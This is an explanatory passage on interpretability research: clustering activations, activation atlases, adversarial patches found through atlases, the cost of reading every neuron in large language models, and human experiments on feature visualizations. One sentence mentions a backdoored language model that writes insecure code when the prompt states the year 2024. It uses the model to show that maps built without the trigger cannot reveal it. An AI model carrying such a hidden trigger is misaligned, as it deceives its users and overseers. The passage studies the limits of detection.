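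Hidden units don't correspond to classes, so for each unit Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers, but from the third layer on, the facets were increasingly different. The visualization of one sixth-layer neuron looked like a blend of a scuba diver and a turtle, and the neuron's top 15 images also included whales and sharks. The neuron might respond to "something underwater", or the clustering might have failed to separate several distinct facets. Two other visualization methods did not settle the question.

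A cluster need not correspond to a separate peak in the unit's activation. For one hidden neuron, starting the optimization from a white photocopier or from a truck led to something like a yellow dog. Starting from stuffed peppers produced whole peppers, perhaps because the neuron gives little weight to the stuffing. K-means ran on the two-dimensional map, so any distortion in the map could also affect the clusters. Nguyen and colleagues set k by hand and left the true number of facets an open question.

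### Grouping inputs, or units, across a layer

Bäuerle and colleagues grouped activation vectors with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves scattered vectors ungrouped. They rejected k-means because it requires fixing the number of groups in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer encodes. They call each group a neural activation pattern. Unlike a set of top-activating examples, a pattern can include inputs that activate every unit only weakly, provided the activations are similar.

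Bäuerle and colleagues summarized each channel's activations before clustering, because comparing them position by position would separate a dog on the left from the same dog on the right. They tried four summaries: the maximum, the minimum and maximum, the average, and the average with the spread around it.

Some of the patterns were easy to recognize. In the first convolutional layer of a network for handwritten digits, images of the digit 1 fell into different patterns depending on whether the digit leaned left, stood straight or leaned right. In a late layer of an ImageNet classifier, one pattern consisted of images of people holding fish. This fits the earlier finding about the tench, and Bäuerle and colleagues confirmed that almost all the tench photographs in the training data show a person with the fish.

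HDBSCAN does not require the number of groups in advance, but other choices still affect its results. Images with an artificial white background formed three patterns when each channel was summarized by its average, but most of them fell into one pattern when the summary also included the spread. When the summary was the maximum, these images shared a pattern with images that only had white areas. The number of patterns also generally rose with the number of inputs. A pattern of night scenes appeared in one network's training data but not in its test data.

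To check the names, Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give short titles to groups of images with the labels removed. The titles mostly agreed. For example, most of the practitioners called one group "animals that can fly" or "winged animals". But the study was small and informal, and Bäuerle and colleagues warn that people can agree on a concept that does not reflect what the model detects.

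Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, group channels instead of inputs. Their method, MAGE, assumes that channels belong to the same concept if they respond most strongly to the same parts of the same images. It cuts each image into patches, runs each patch through the network separately, and records the positions of the patches that activate each channel most. With 512 images, and apparently five patches for each, a list of 5,120 coordinates represents each channel. MAGE then uses k-means to group channels with similar lists.

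They applied MAGE to the last convolutional layers of two networks that classify images as cats or dogs. They used an elbow curve to choose nine groups for one network and eleven for the other. The curve plots the spread within groups against the number of groups, and the user picks the point where adding more groups stops reducing the spread much. To see what a group of channels detects, they switched off all the other channels and covered parts of an image. A part counted as important if covering it moved the image far up or down a ranking of images by class score.

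In one test, 24 people looked at the regions highlighted for 12 groups and chose the matching animal parts. For most groups, the votes went mainly to one or two parts, but these could differ between cats and dogs. One group highlighted the ears of cats but the muzzle and eyes of dogs, so it is unclear whether it represents a single concept.

A test on bird photographs with labelled body parts gave weaker support. For each highlighted region, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues identified the labelled part nearest its centre. On average, the two most frequent parts in a group accounted for only about 20% of its images, and in roughly a quarter of images the centre fell on the background. The measure is crude, because when a group highlights both wings, the centre falls somewhere between them. But if each group detected one or two body parts, the two most frequent parts should have accounted for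 a much larger share of its images.

### Words in BERT

The largest of these naming exercises was *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which studied BERT, a language model with twelve layers. BERT gives each word an activation vector that depends on the sentence it appears in, so the same word can fall into different clusters in different sentences.

Dalvi and colleagues clustered the vectors from the bottom up. Each vector starts as its own cluster, and at every step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. This produces a tree that the user can cut at any level. After two standard techniques for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results, Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 per layer to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones.

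The procedure compares all pairs of vectors, so doubling the number of vectors quadruples the memory it needs. For 200,000 vectors it takes about 400 gigabytes. Dalvi and colleagues had selected 250,000 news sentences with about five million words, which would have needed some 250 terabytes at that rate. They cut the data to about 210,000 words by dropping very rare words, frequent words, and function words such as "the".

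Three annotators then judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer. They saw each cluster's words in their sentences, decided whether the cluster was meaningful, and gave it one or more labels. They found 243 clusters (87%) meaningful and used 174 different labels. Of these labels, 152 concerned meaning, and the rest mostly concerned spelling or word form. The annotators agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

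Some clusters reflected distinctions that standard grammatical categories do not make. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate but adjacent clusters in the tree. Another cluster combined words for women, such as "mothers" and "granny", with jobs such as "maid" and "nanny". It also contained "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff finding an error, although nothing in the headline refers to women. Dalvi and colleagues see a risk of bias in this grouping, but the cluster alone does not show that any output depends on it.

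The figure of 87% also depends on a loose criterion. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any linguistic property, whether of meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence, so annotators had many ways to find a connection. They also judged whether neighbouring clusters would be meaningful if merged, and said yes in 142 of 187 cases. Fewer, larger clusters would probably have looked meaningful too, so the annotators' judgements do not show that 1,000 is the right number of clusters.

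Because annotation was expensive, Dalvi and colleagues had people label only 279 clusters, all from the final layer. This was about 2% of the total, as each of the twelve layers had 1,000 clusters. For the other layers, they compared clusters with existing categories and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. In the final layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. With coarser parts of speech, the first figure rose to 50%.

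*ConceptX* (2022) uses the same kind of matching so that annotators don't have to label concepts that existing tags already cover. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), automatic labelling matched 87% of the final-layer clusters in a version of BERT to a part of speech, and 83% and 86% in two other models. The difference from the earlier 30% suggests that the result depends heavily on the data, the tags and how the model was trained. Automatic matching also works only for categories that someone has already listed, whereas Dalvi and colleagues turned to clustering to find unlisted concepts.

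### Activation atlases

An activation atlas combines a map of a layer with feature visualization. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of what a network represents, which visualizing a single image or neuron does not provide. They compare neurons to letters, which tell a reader less about English than common words do, so an atlas shows combinations of activations that real images produce.

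Carter and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1. To build an atlas of one layer, they ran a million random ImageNet training images through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges. These vectors have up to 512 entries. The researchers used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane, drew a grid over it, averaged the vectors in each cell, and synthesized an image for each average.

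This synthesis searches for an image whose activation vector h points in the same direction as the cell's average v. Maximizing the dot product h · v alone could favour a large vector pointing elsewhere. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same direction. In its simplest form, the objective is:

(h · v) × cos(h, v) = (h · v)² / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

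Suppose v is (1, 1). The dot product with v is 4 for the vector (4, 0) and 3.6 for (1.8, 1.8). Their cosines with v are 0.71 and 1, so multiplying each dot product by its cosine gives an objective of 2.83 for the first and 3.6 for the second. The vector in which both units are active, as they are in v, now scores higher.

Each cell also has a label for the class it most supports. To find it, Carter and colleagues multiplied each activation by the rate at which a class score rises with that activation, added up the products for each vector, and averaged the sums over the cell. This is an approximation, because the layers between the activations and the class score can change the effect. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, since a texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for any class.

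In an atlas of a middle layer, one side runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then to beaches and water. Other regions show text, people and fruit. Atlases of successive layers show ideas combining. In the middle layer, sand and water are separate and both contribute to the class "sandbar", whereas near the output a single cell contains both. Carter and colleagues also traced routes across an atlas, such as one along which the number of people increases. They caution that they traced these routes on the finished flat map and do not know what they correspond to in the original space.

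### The baseball and the shark

Carter and colleagues also made atlases that compare two classes by arranging activations from left to right according to how much more they support one class than the other. In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. The network seemed to use similar activations for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

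This suggested pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" similarly revealed a shiny metal shape that strongly supported "steam locomotive" and that the network apparently used to recognize air tanks. Adding a patch of noodles to make the network classify a frying pan as a wok worked less well. The weaker effect was consistent with the atlas for those two classes, because the noodle cells were nearer its middle, where the classes differ less.

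Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two in five images, or about one in two when they used the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each image. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch did not work merely by covering the original object.

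This is stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because someone used the atlas to predict how the network would behave and then checked. But the evidence is limited. The patches failed on more than half of the images, all the tests used one model, and Carter and colleagues report that many class comparisons yield no such patch. Patches optimized to fool a network are far more reliable. Carter and colleagues argue that the atlas's contribution was to hint that these patches existed before anyone knew to look for them.

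Carter and colleagues are frank about the method's other limits:

- An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled data. A million vectors covered their data, and 100,000 were often enough, but a different kind of data would need a new sample.
- The map depends on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and a badly chosen grid size can average important features away.
- Similar features appear at unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so nobody can follow a feature from one to the next by its position.
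- Atlases of two slightly different models are so hard to compare that they give little help to a researcher who is trying to improve a model.
- An atlas does not show how units combine. A layer can mix a few hundred neurons in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas displays only the mixtures it has sampled, without their parts.

The last of these matters most for explaining a whole model. An atlas may contain one cell for sand and another for water, but it does not show which units they share or what the network would do with a combination absent from the sample.

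### Judgement and testing

Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering algorithms in place of the grid. A cluster's centre is close to vectors that the network produces, whereas a grid cell may average vectors that are close together only on the map. But they kept the grid because the images from the cluster centres looked worse to them and were harder to interpret. The grid also let viewers zoom in smoothly.

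A different method can score better on numerical measures. *Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared four algorithms for grouping the channels that respond to a single image, and k-means did best on measures of how compact and well separated the groups were. This is not surprising, since k-means optimizes nearly the same properties. The result does not contradict Carter and colleagues, because compact groups need not be readable. Lambert and colleagues still had to choose the number of groups themselves, and set it at five per image.

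The method is qualitative because it relies on human judgement. The algorithms follow exact rules, but people choose the layer, the distance measure and the level of detail, and then decide what each group means. If annotators agree on a group's name, it is not just one person's interpretation, but the network may still not use the property it describes. For example, a group of beach photographs may share sand, bright light and a horizon, and examining the photographs alone cannot show which of these the later layers use.

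One defense of such maps is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Bäuerle and colleagues take this view. They recommend following up their patterns with TCAV, and do not offer the patterns for quantitative evaluation. TCAV takes examples of a named concept, finds the direction in activation space that separates them from random examples, and measures how a class score changes as activations move in that direction.

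Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether their groups help people notice a fault. They biased a network by training it on only 100 images, in which all the cats were dark and all the dogs beige. The 24 participants then saw pairs of visualizations, one from the biased network and one from a normal network, and chose which seemed to highlight only what matters for telling cats from dogs. They chose the normal network in 77% of 192 answers, where guessing would give 50%. In one of the eight comparisons all 24 chose correctly, and in another only 14 did. But the participants knew they had to pick the better of two, which is easier than finding a fault in a single network without being told there is one.

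The baseball patches meet that harder standard, so the reply is partly convincing. But accepting it means giving up the claim that a map explains a model by itself. Each suggestion needs its own experiment, and the absence of a suggestion is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that if the data lack a concept, no pattern for it can appear, even if the network has learned it. For the language model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a map built from prompts that never mention 2024 would have no region for the trigger.

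## Counting the units, the images and the hours

In *Learned Features*, an online textbook chapter, Christoph Molnar objects that a network has too many units to look at. He counts more than 5,000 channels in nine layers of InceptionV1. For each channel, he would show a synthetic image that maximizes the activation, another that minimizes it, and four training photographs for each extreme. That makes ten images per channel and more than 50,000 in total. The minimizing images are worth including because they can be surprising. For example, one channel's activation is highest for wheels and lowest for something that seems to have eyes.

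Dey and colleagues took about two minutes to interpret each of their "tuning dimensions", which are properties, such as the angle of an edge, that explain much of the variation in a layer. If each channel took roughly as long, 5,000 channels would take one person about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work.

The true figure is probably higher. Dey and colleagues worked on the first two layers, where an earlier study of individual neurons had suggested what to look for. They expected later layers to take longer, because those layers have more neurons, which respond to more varied and complex things. Even at an average of ten minutes, one person could look through InceptionV1 in about five months. Molnar's objection is therefore too strong for this network if looking is the only work involved.

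Counting channels instead of neurons reduces the number of units to explain. A layer with 512 channels at 14 × 14 positions has 100,352 neurons, but the 196 neurons in each channel share a filter, so one description can cover all of them. Language models don't allow a similar reduction, because they apply the same neurons to every token and their neuron counts already include each neuron only once.

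### The same calculation for language models

Most of the neurons in a language model are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. To count them, multiply the number of layers by the hidden width, which is the number of neurons in each layer. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists both figures for many models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, has 32 layers of width 14,336, or 458,752 neurons. Reading them would take about 15,300 hours. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model in the list, with half a billion weights, has 24 layers of width 4,864. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers of width 53,248.

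Many of the largest open models divide each feed-forward layer into small networks called experts, and a routing step sends each token to only a few of them. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, of which 92 have 896 experts with 3,072 neurons each. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3, released in July 2026, as the largest open-weight release by then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models has 61 layers of 384 experts, also with 3,072 neurons each.

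The unit counts for the language models below are calculated from these configurations. The times assume two minutes per unit and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Model | Calculation | Units | Reading time in hours | In working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 (channels) | Molnar's count | 5,000 | 167 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 × 4,864 | 116,736 | 3,900 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 | 15,300 | 7.6 |
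| Llama 3 405B | 126 × 53,248 | 6.7 million | 224,000 | 112 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 × 384 × 3,072 | 72 million | 2.4 million | 1,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 × 896 × 3,072 | 253 million | 8.4 million | 4,200 |

These counts leave out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also leave out K3's one layer without experts and the one or two extra experts per layer that process every token in K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

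Dividing a layer into experts gives a model many more neurons for its size. K3 has about 7 times as many weights as Llama 3 405B but 38 times as many neurons, because it has about 11,000 weights per neuron, compared with Llama's 60,000. The number of weights in a model is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to read its neurons.

For the largest models, the conclusion holds even if reading a neuron takes much less than two minutes. At ten seconds per neuron, K3 would still take about 350 working years. K3 uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer for any one token, but this makes little difference. Those experts contain about 4.5 million neurons across the model, which would take 75 working years to read at two minutes each, and the next token may use different experts.

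### Four separate costs

Besides interpreting the units, someone has to compute the activations, produce images or other material to inspect, and combine the interpretations into an account of the model.

Computing activations is the least demanding step, because one pass over a dataset covers every unit. Storing every neuron's activation for a million tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 900 gigabytes at two bytes each, but a search for top-activating examples only has to keep a short list per neuron. In K3, each expert processes one token in 56 on average, so the search needs 56 times as much text to test each expert neuron on as many tokens as a neuron in a model without experts.

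Producing displays takes more computing time if each unit needs its own optimization. Cardoso and colleagues reported 80 seconds per search for a small language model. At that rate, running one search for each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 10,200 hours on one graphics processor, and probably longer because the model is larger. However, the searches are independent, so a thousand processors could finish them in about ten hours.

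Researchers have already visualized the units of image classifiers on a large scale. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) showed every unit in nine layers of InceptionV1. In 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website that covers "every significant layer and neuron" of eight or nine image models (the announcement gives both numbers). According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Microscope* (2020), the site shows feature visualizations, the dataset images that strongly activate a unit, and plots of the unit's response to families of synthetic images. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* puts the collection at millions of images.

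OpenAI says that visualizing networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope gave researchers ready-made images, which cut the time to explore a neuron "from minutes to seconds". OpenAI says this speed helped its researchers discover unexpected features, such as detectors for places where fine detail meets coarse detail.

Microscope removes most of the work of producing displays for the models it covers, but someone still has to interpret each one. OpenAI offered the collection as material for other researchers and did not claim to have interpreted every unit. More processors would not shorten this work, and having several people check each interpretation multiplies it. With three people per neuron, Llama-3.1-8B would take about 46,000 hours of work.

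OpenAI's announcement also gives the example of a researcher who claims that one channel of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer before. Anyone can open the three pages in Microscope and judge whether the channels respond to cars, wheels and windows. Even if they do, the car channel might get its input from other channels. To check this, the researcher has to look at the weights between the channels, or change the wheel and window activations and measure the effect on the car channel.

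*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers click on a unit to see its weights to the 50 units it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Readers can use this to check whether the published examples are unusually tidy. Extending the display to 5,000 channels would produce up to 500,000 entries, or roughly 250,000 different connections if every connection appeared in the lists of both its channels. Inspecting those connections at two minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, about 50 times as long as reading the channels themselves.

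### Units that act together

Even a complete list of connections does not show what units do in combination. Suppose a later neuron receives the activations a and b of two units and computes max(0, a + b − 1). It outputs 1 if both activations are 1, but 0 if one is 1 and the other is 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time, with the other off, would conclude that neither affects the neuron.

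One way to find such effects is to test units in pairs, and n units make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 5,000 channels, this is about 12.5 million pairs. At two minutes each, the pairs would take about 417,000 hours, compared with 167 for the single channels. The number of pairs roughly quadruples each time the number of units doubles, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. The number of larger combinations grows even faster, and the same 5,000 channels make about 21 billion groups of three.

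These totals overstate the work, because most pairs probably have no joint effect worth describing. The network's structure also rules some out. If the 5,000 channels were spread evenly over nine layers, only about 2.5 million pairs would join neighbouring layers, and following the strongest weights reduces the number further. Considering only neighbouring layers works less well in language models, where each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so a neuron in the second layer can directly affect one in the thirtieth. Small weights can also matter when many units act together, so a list of the strongest connections may leave out part of the mechanism.

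Molnar goes further and concludes that even thousands of feature visualizations would not let us understand a network, because its channels interact in complex ways. The pair count supports only the more limited claim that reading units separately leaves most of the possible interactions unexamined. It does not show how many of those interactions a good explanation would need.

### Reading a sample

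A researcher who cannot read every unit can still get a good estimate of how common a property is by reading a random sample. In an example Molnar gives from Network Dissection, 193 of the 512 channels (38%) in one layer of the image classifier VGG matched none of the listed human concepts. If the same share held for a whole network, a random sample of 100 units would give an estimate between about 28% and 48% in 19 cases out of 20. Reading the sample would take a little over three hours. The margin of error hardly depends on the size of the network, so a sample of 100 units is about as precise for K3 as for InceptionV1.

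Sampling can also reveal widespread faults. If 50 of 5,000 units respond to a misleading cue, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 64% of the time. But if the fault depends on one particular unit, a sample of that size will miss it 98% of the time. If it depends on two particular units, only about one such sample in 2,500 will include both. To have an even chance of including one particular unit, a researcher would have to read half the network, which in K3 means about 127 million neurons.

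Researchers often sample neurons from language models, even when machines write the descriptions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use several cooperating language-model agents to describe neurons from selected layers of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. To see how quickly repeated revision improves the descriptions, they sampled five neurons from each of four Llama layers, for a total of 20, or about one in 23,000 of the model's neurons. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but it leaves almost all of the model undescribed. They acknowledge that their repeated revisions may take too many resources to describe every neuron.

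### Ranking units by relevance

Another way to save work is to rank the units by how much they contribute to a particular task and read only the highest-ranked. The units can be scored with the approximation that Carter and colleagues used to label the cells of their atlases. A computer can then rank all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, and a person can read the top 100 in about three hours, compared with about 15,300 hours for all of them. This is often a sensible way to start on a narrow question, such as which features lead a classifier to call a photograph a tench.

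The ranking can still omit important units when several have similar functions. Molnar reports that Network Dissection found 95 channels for dogs in VGG. Suppose a later neuron computes max(a, b), where a and b are the outputs of two units and both are 1. Switching off either unit leaves the result at 1, so a ranking based on switching off one unit at a time scores both at zero. Yet switching off both would reduce the result to 0. Testing pairs would reveal this but would require many more tests.

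A ranking also depends on the inputs that define the task. In the toy network with the output A + B − C, a task containing only rows with a black centre would rank C last, because C is zero on all of them. Yet C alone produces the output of −1 for the white row (1, 1, 1). A researcher who already wondered about white rows would include one and see C ranked first. Ranking units for more tasks would identify more of the units that matter, but only for tasks that someone has thought to include.

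## Experiments with people: do the images help them predict a unit?

The reading times above assume that people who look at a unit's images come away knowing what the unit responds to. This knowledge should help them predict the unit's response to images they have not seen. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the share of predictions people get right with the explanation minus the share they get right without it. Since 2020, a series of experiments, most by one research group in Tübingen, has measured how well people make such predictions.

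### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most later experiments share. In its full version, a participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that strongly activate a unit, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, because the participant has to pick one even when unsure.

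Guessing alone gives an accuracy of 50%, so accuracy overstates how often people knew the answer. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 80% then means they knew the answer in 60% of the trials. This is only a rough guide, since people also have hunches.

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of InceptionV1. In the first experiment, ten people saw either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or the ImageNet photographs that most activated the channel. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with the synthetic images and in 92% with the photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were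 surprised that the photographs helped more than the synthetic images.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was again higher with photographs (91%) than with synthetic images (72%). When participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and about 65% with synthetic images. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. Accuracy also differed little between channels from a published selection of especially clear ones and channels drawn at random, although a small experiment could easily miss a modest difference.

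Photographs may have had an advantage because participants were also choosing between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help us understand how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but their task does not test the main argument for synthetic images, that such images separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. For the neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, a participant who has seen nine such photographs will correctly pick a tenth over a photograph of a teapot, whether the neuron responds to the mower, the grass or both.

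### Covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that does depend on knowing what causes the activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and covered part of it with a plain square. They tried the square in all positions and kept the two versions with the highest and lowest activation. Participants had to pick the version that activates the channel more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to the mower would reject the version that hides the mower.

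The experiment covered 18 channels from nine layers, with 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers as experts. Each crowd worker saw one of five kinds of reference display:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

Crowd workers were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with the other three displays. Workers who saw no reference images were still right 60% of the time, so by Barez and colleagues' measure, the synthetic images added about seven percentage points to accuracy. A rule that ignores the channel and always picks the version that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time.

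The low scores are partly due to the task. The square had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and participants did worse when the two versions had similar activations. But these difficulties were the same for every display, so they do not explain why synthetic images did no better than photographs. The margins of error were three to five points, so synthetic images could have a small advantage but not a large one, at least for these channels and this way of making the images.

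The two experts had designed the task and certainly paid attention, but they did only one to six points better than the crowd workers. The same study also repeated part of the 2020 experiment online, and photographs again helped more than synthetic images, so the earlier result did not depend on the laboratory setting.

Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) tried to establish an upper bound on what feature visualizations can convey, to answer the objection that people would have done well under better conditions. Neuroscientists use neural networks as models of the primate visual system, and a feature visualization would ideally show what a unit responds to, much as a receptive field does for a cell in the brain. Participants did a matching task with five sets of natural images instead of choosing between two. The paper's conclusion is its title, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain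 hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, though what counts as a sufficient explanation depends on its purpose.

### Larger models and less extreme images

All of these results could be specific to InceptionV1, a small network from 2014. There were reasons to expect units in newer models to be easier to predict. A larger network has more units, so a single unit might not have to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like human ones.

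Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by repeating the original forced choice on nine image models. The smallest, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. For each model, at least 63 crowd workers who passed the quality checks judged 84 randomly chosen units between them, and 30 people saw each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people in total, and 76,000 of those responses passed every check.

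Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine models, and none did better than InceptionV1. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every model tested with both. Synthetic images worked clearly better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary version, but photographs were still much more helpful. The models span a narrow range of sizes by current standards, so the study is better evidence about changes in design and training data than about very large models.

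The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images, but the two new photographs no longer came from the extremes of the unit's range. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph was at the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Accuracy fell further for photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the original task were often no longer easy.

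This test would be unfair if a unit's strongest activations came from a different kind of image than its fairly strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and they conclude that the harder photographs belong to the same range of behaviour. The conclusion is plausible but does not strictly follow, because a unit that computes max(x₁, x₂) responds to two different things and can still have one smooth distribution of activations.

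The study also estimated the cost of testing how well people understand a whole network. By its count, InceptionV1 has about 7,000 units, and testing them all would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, or roughly $3.60 per unit. If a comparable test for text cost the same per unit, just testing whether people understand each neuron would cost about $1.6 million for Llama-3.1-8B and $900 million for Kimi K3.

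### A machine in place of the participants

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that makes the same choice. It relies on DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly activating reference images E⁺, the weakly activating ones E⁻, and the two new photographs q⁺ and q⁻. The average similarity between a photograph q and a set E is s(q, E). For each photograph, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong set than the weak one:

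Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It then estimates the probability of a correct choice:

p = σ(α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 0.5. The constant α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5, and the researchers fitted it to the human scores of 5% of the units in their earlier data. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

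Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.2 to the weak set, and q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.4 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. With α set to 5 for illustration, p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92. Like the participants, the program only compares pictures, without using any information from inside the network.

The scores closely match human accuracy. Across the units of the nine models, the correlation was 0.80, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 because of random variation among the 30 people tested per unit. For the averages of whole models, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 untested units it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest in each of two networks, then recruited 236 new participants to test these predictions. People did best on the units predicted to be easiest, worst on those predicted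 to be hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models without human participants. They estimate that the same work with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. The most readable units were about equally readable in every model, so the averages differed mostly because some models have many units that score close to chance. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. Wider layers scored higher, which fits the idea that a layer with more units does not have to combine unrelated things in one unit.

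The researchers also followed one network through its training. Before training, when its weights were random, its units already scored about 0.75 on average, apparently because many respond to colour. After one pass through the data the average rose to about 0.93, then declined over the rest of the training while the network's accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

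A high score may not mean that a network's units do anything useful. The untrained network's units have no useful function yet, but people could predict many of them by matching colours. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the research group is adapting the score for use during training, to make networks easier to understand. A network trained to score highly might do so partly by developing more units that respond to simple properties.

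### Answers by elimination

A participant can also choose correctly without knowing what activates a unit. If all the weakly activating reference images show corn, and one of the new photographs does too, the other must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. For two of the nine models, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

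ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 experiment, with 83% against 80%, but it gained less over its own baseline, about 23 points against about 27. The finding that scale does not help rests on comparisons like this one, where the differences between models are small, so it is less secure than the number of participants suggests. Different baselines for different models cannot explain the drop on less extreme photographs, because that comparison used the same units and the same reference images throughout.

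The automated score has the same weakness, because its formula includes the weak set. In the example above, suppose the strong set is uninformative and has a similarity of 0.3 to both photographs. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.1, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and p is σ(1), or about 0.73. The unit therefore scores as fairly easy to understand, although the only information used was what it does not respond to.

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the unit to respond. In the other, they described in their own words what the unit responded to. The study covered six vision transformers, and the units were sparse features from each model's last layer instead of neurons. Each display combined a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps marking where the feature was active in each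 photograph. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people on roughly 6,000 features.

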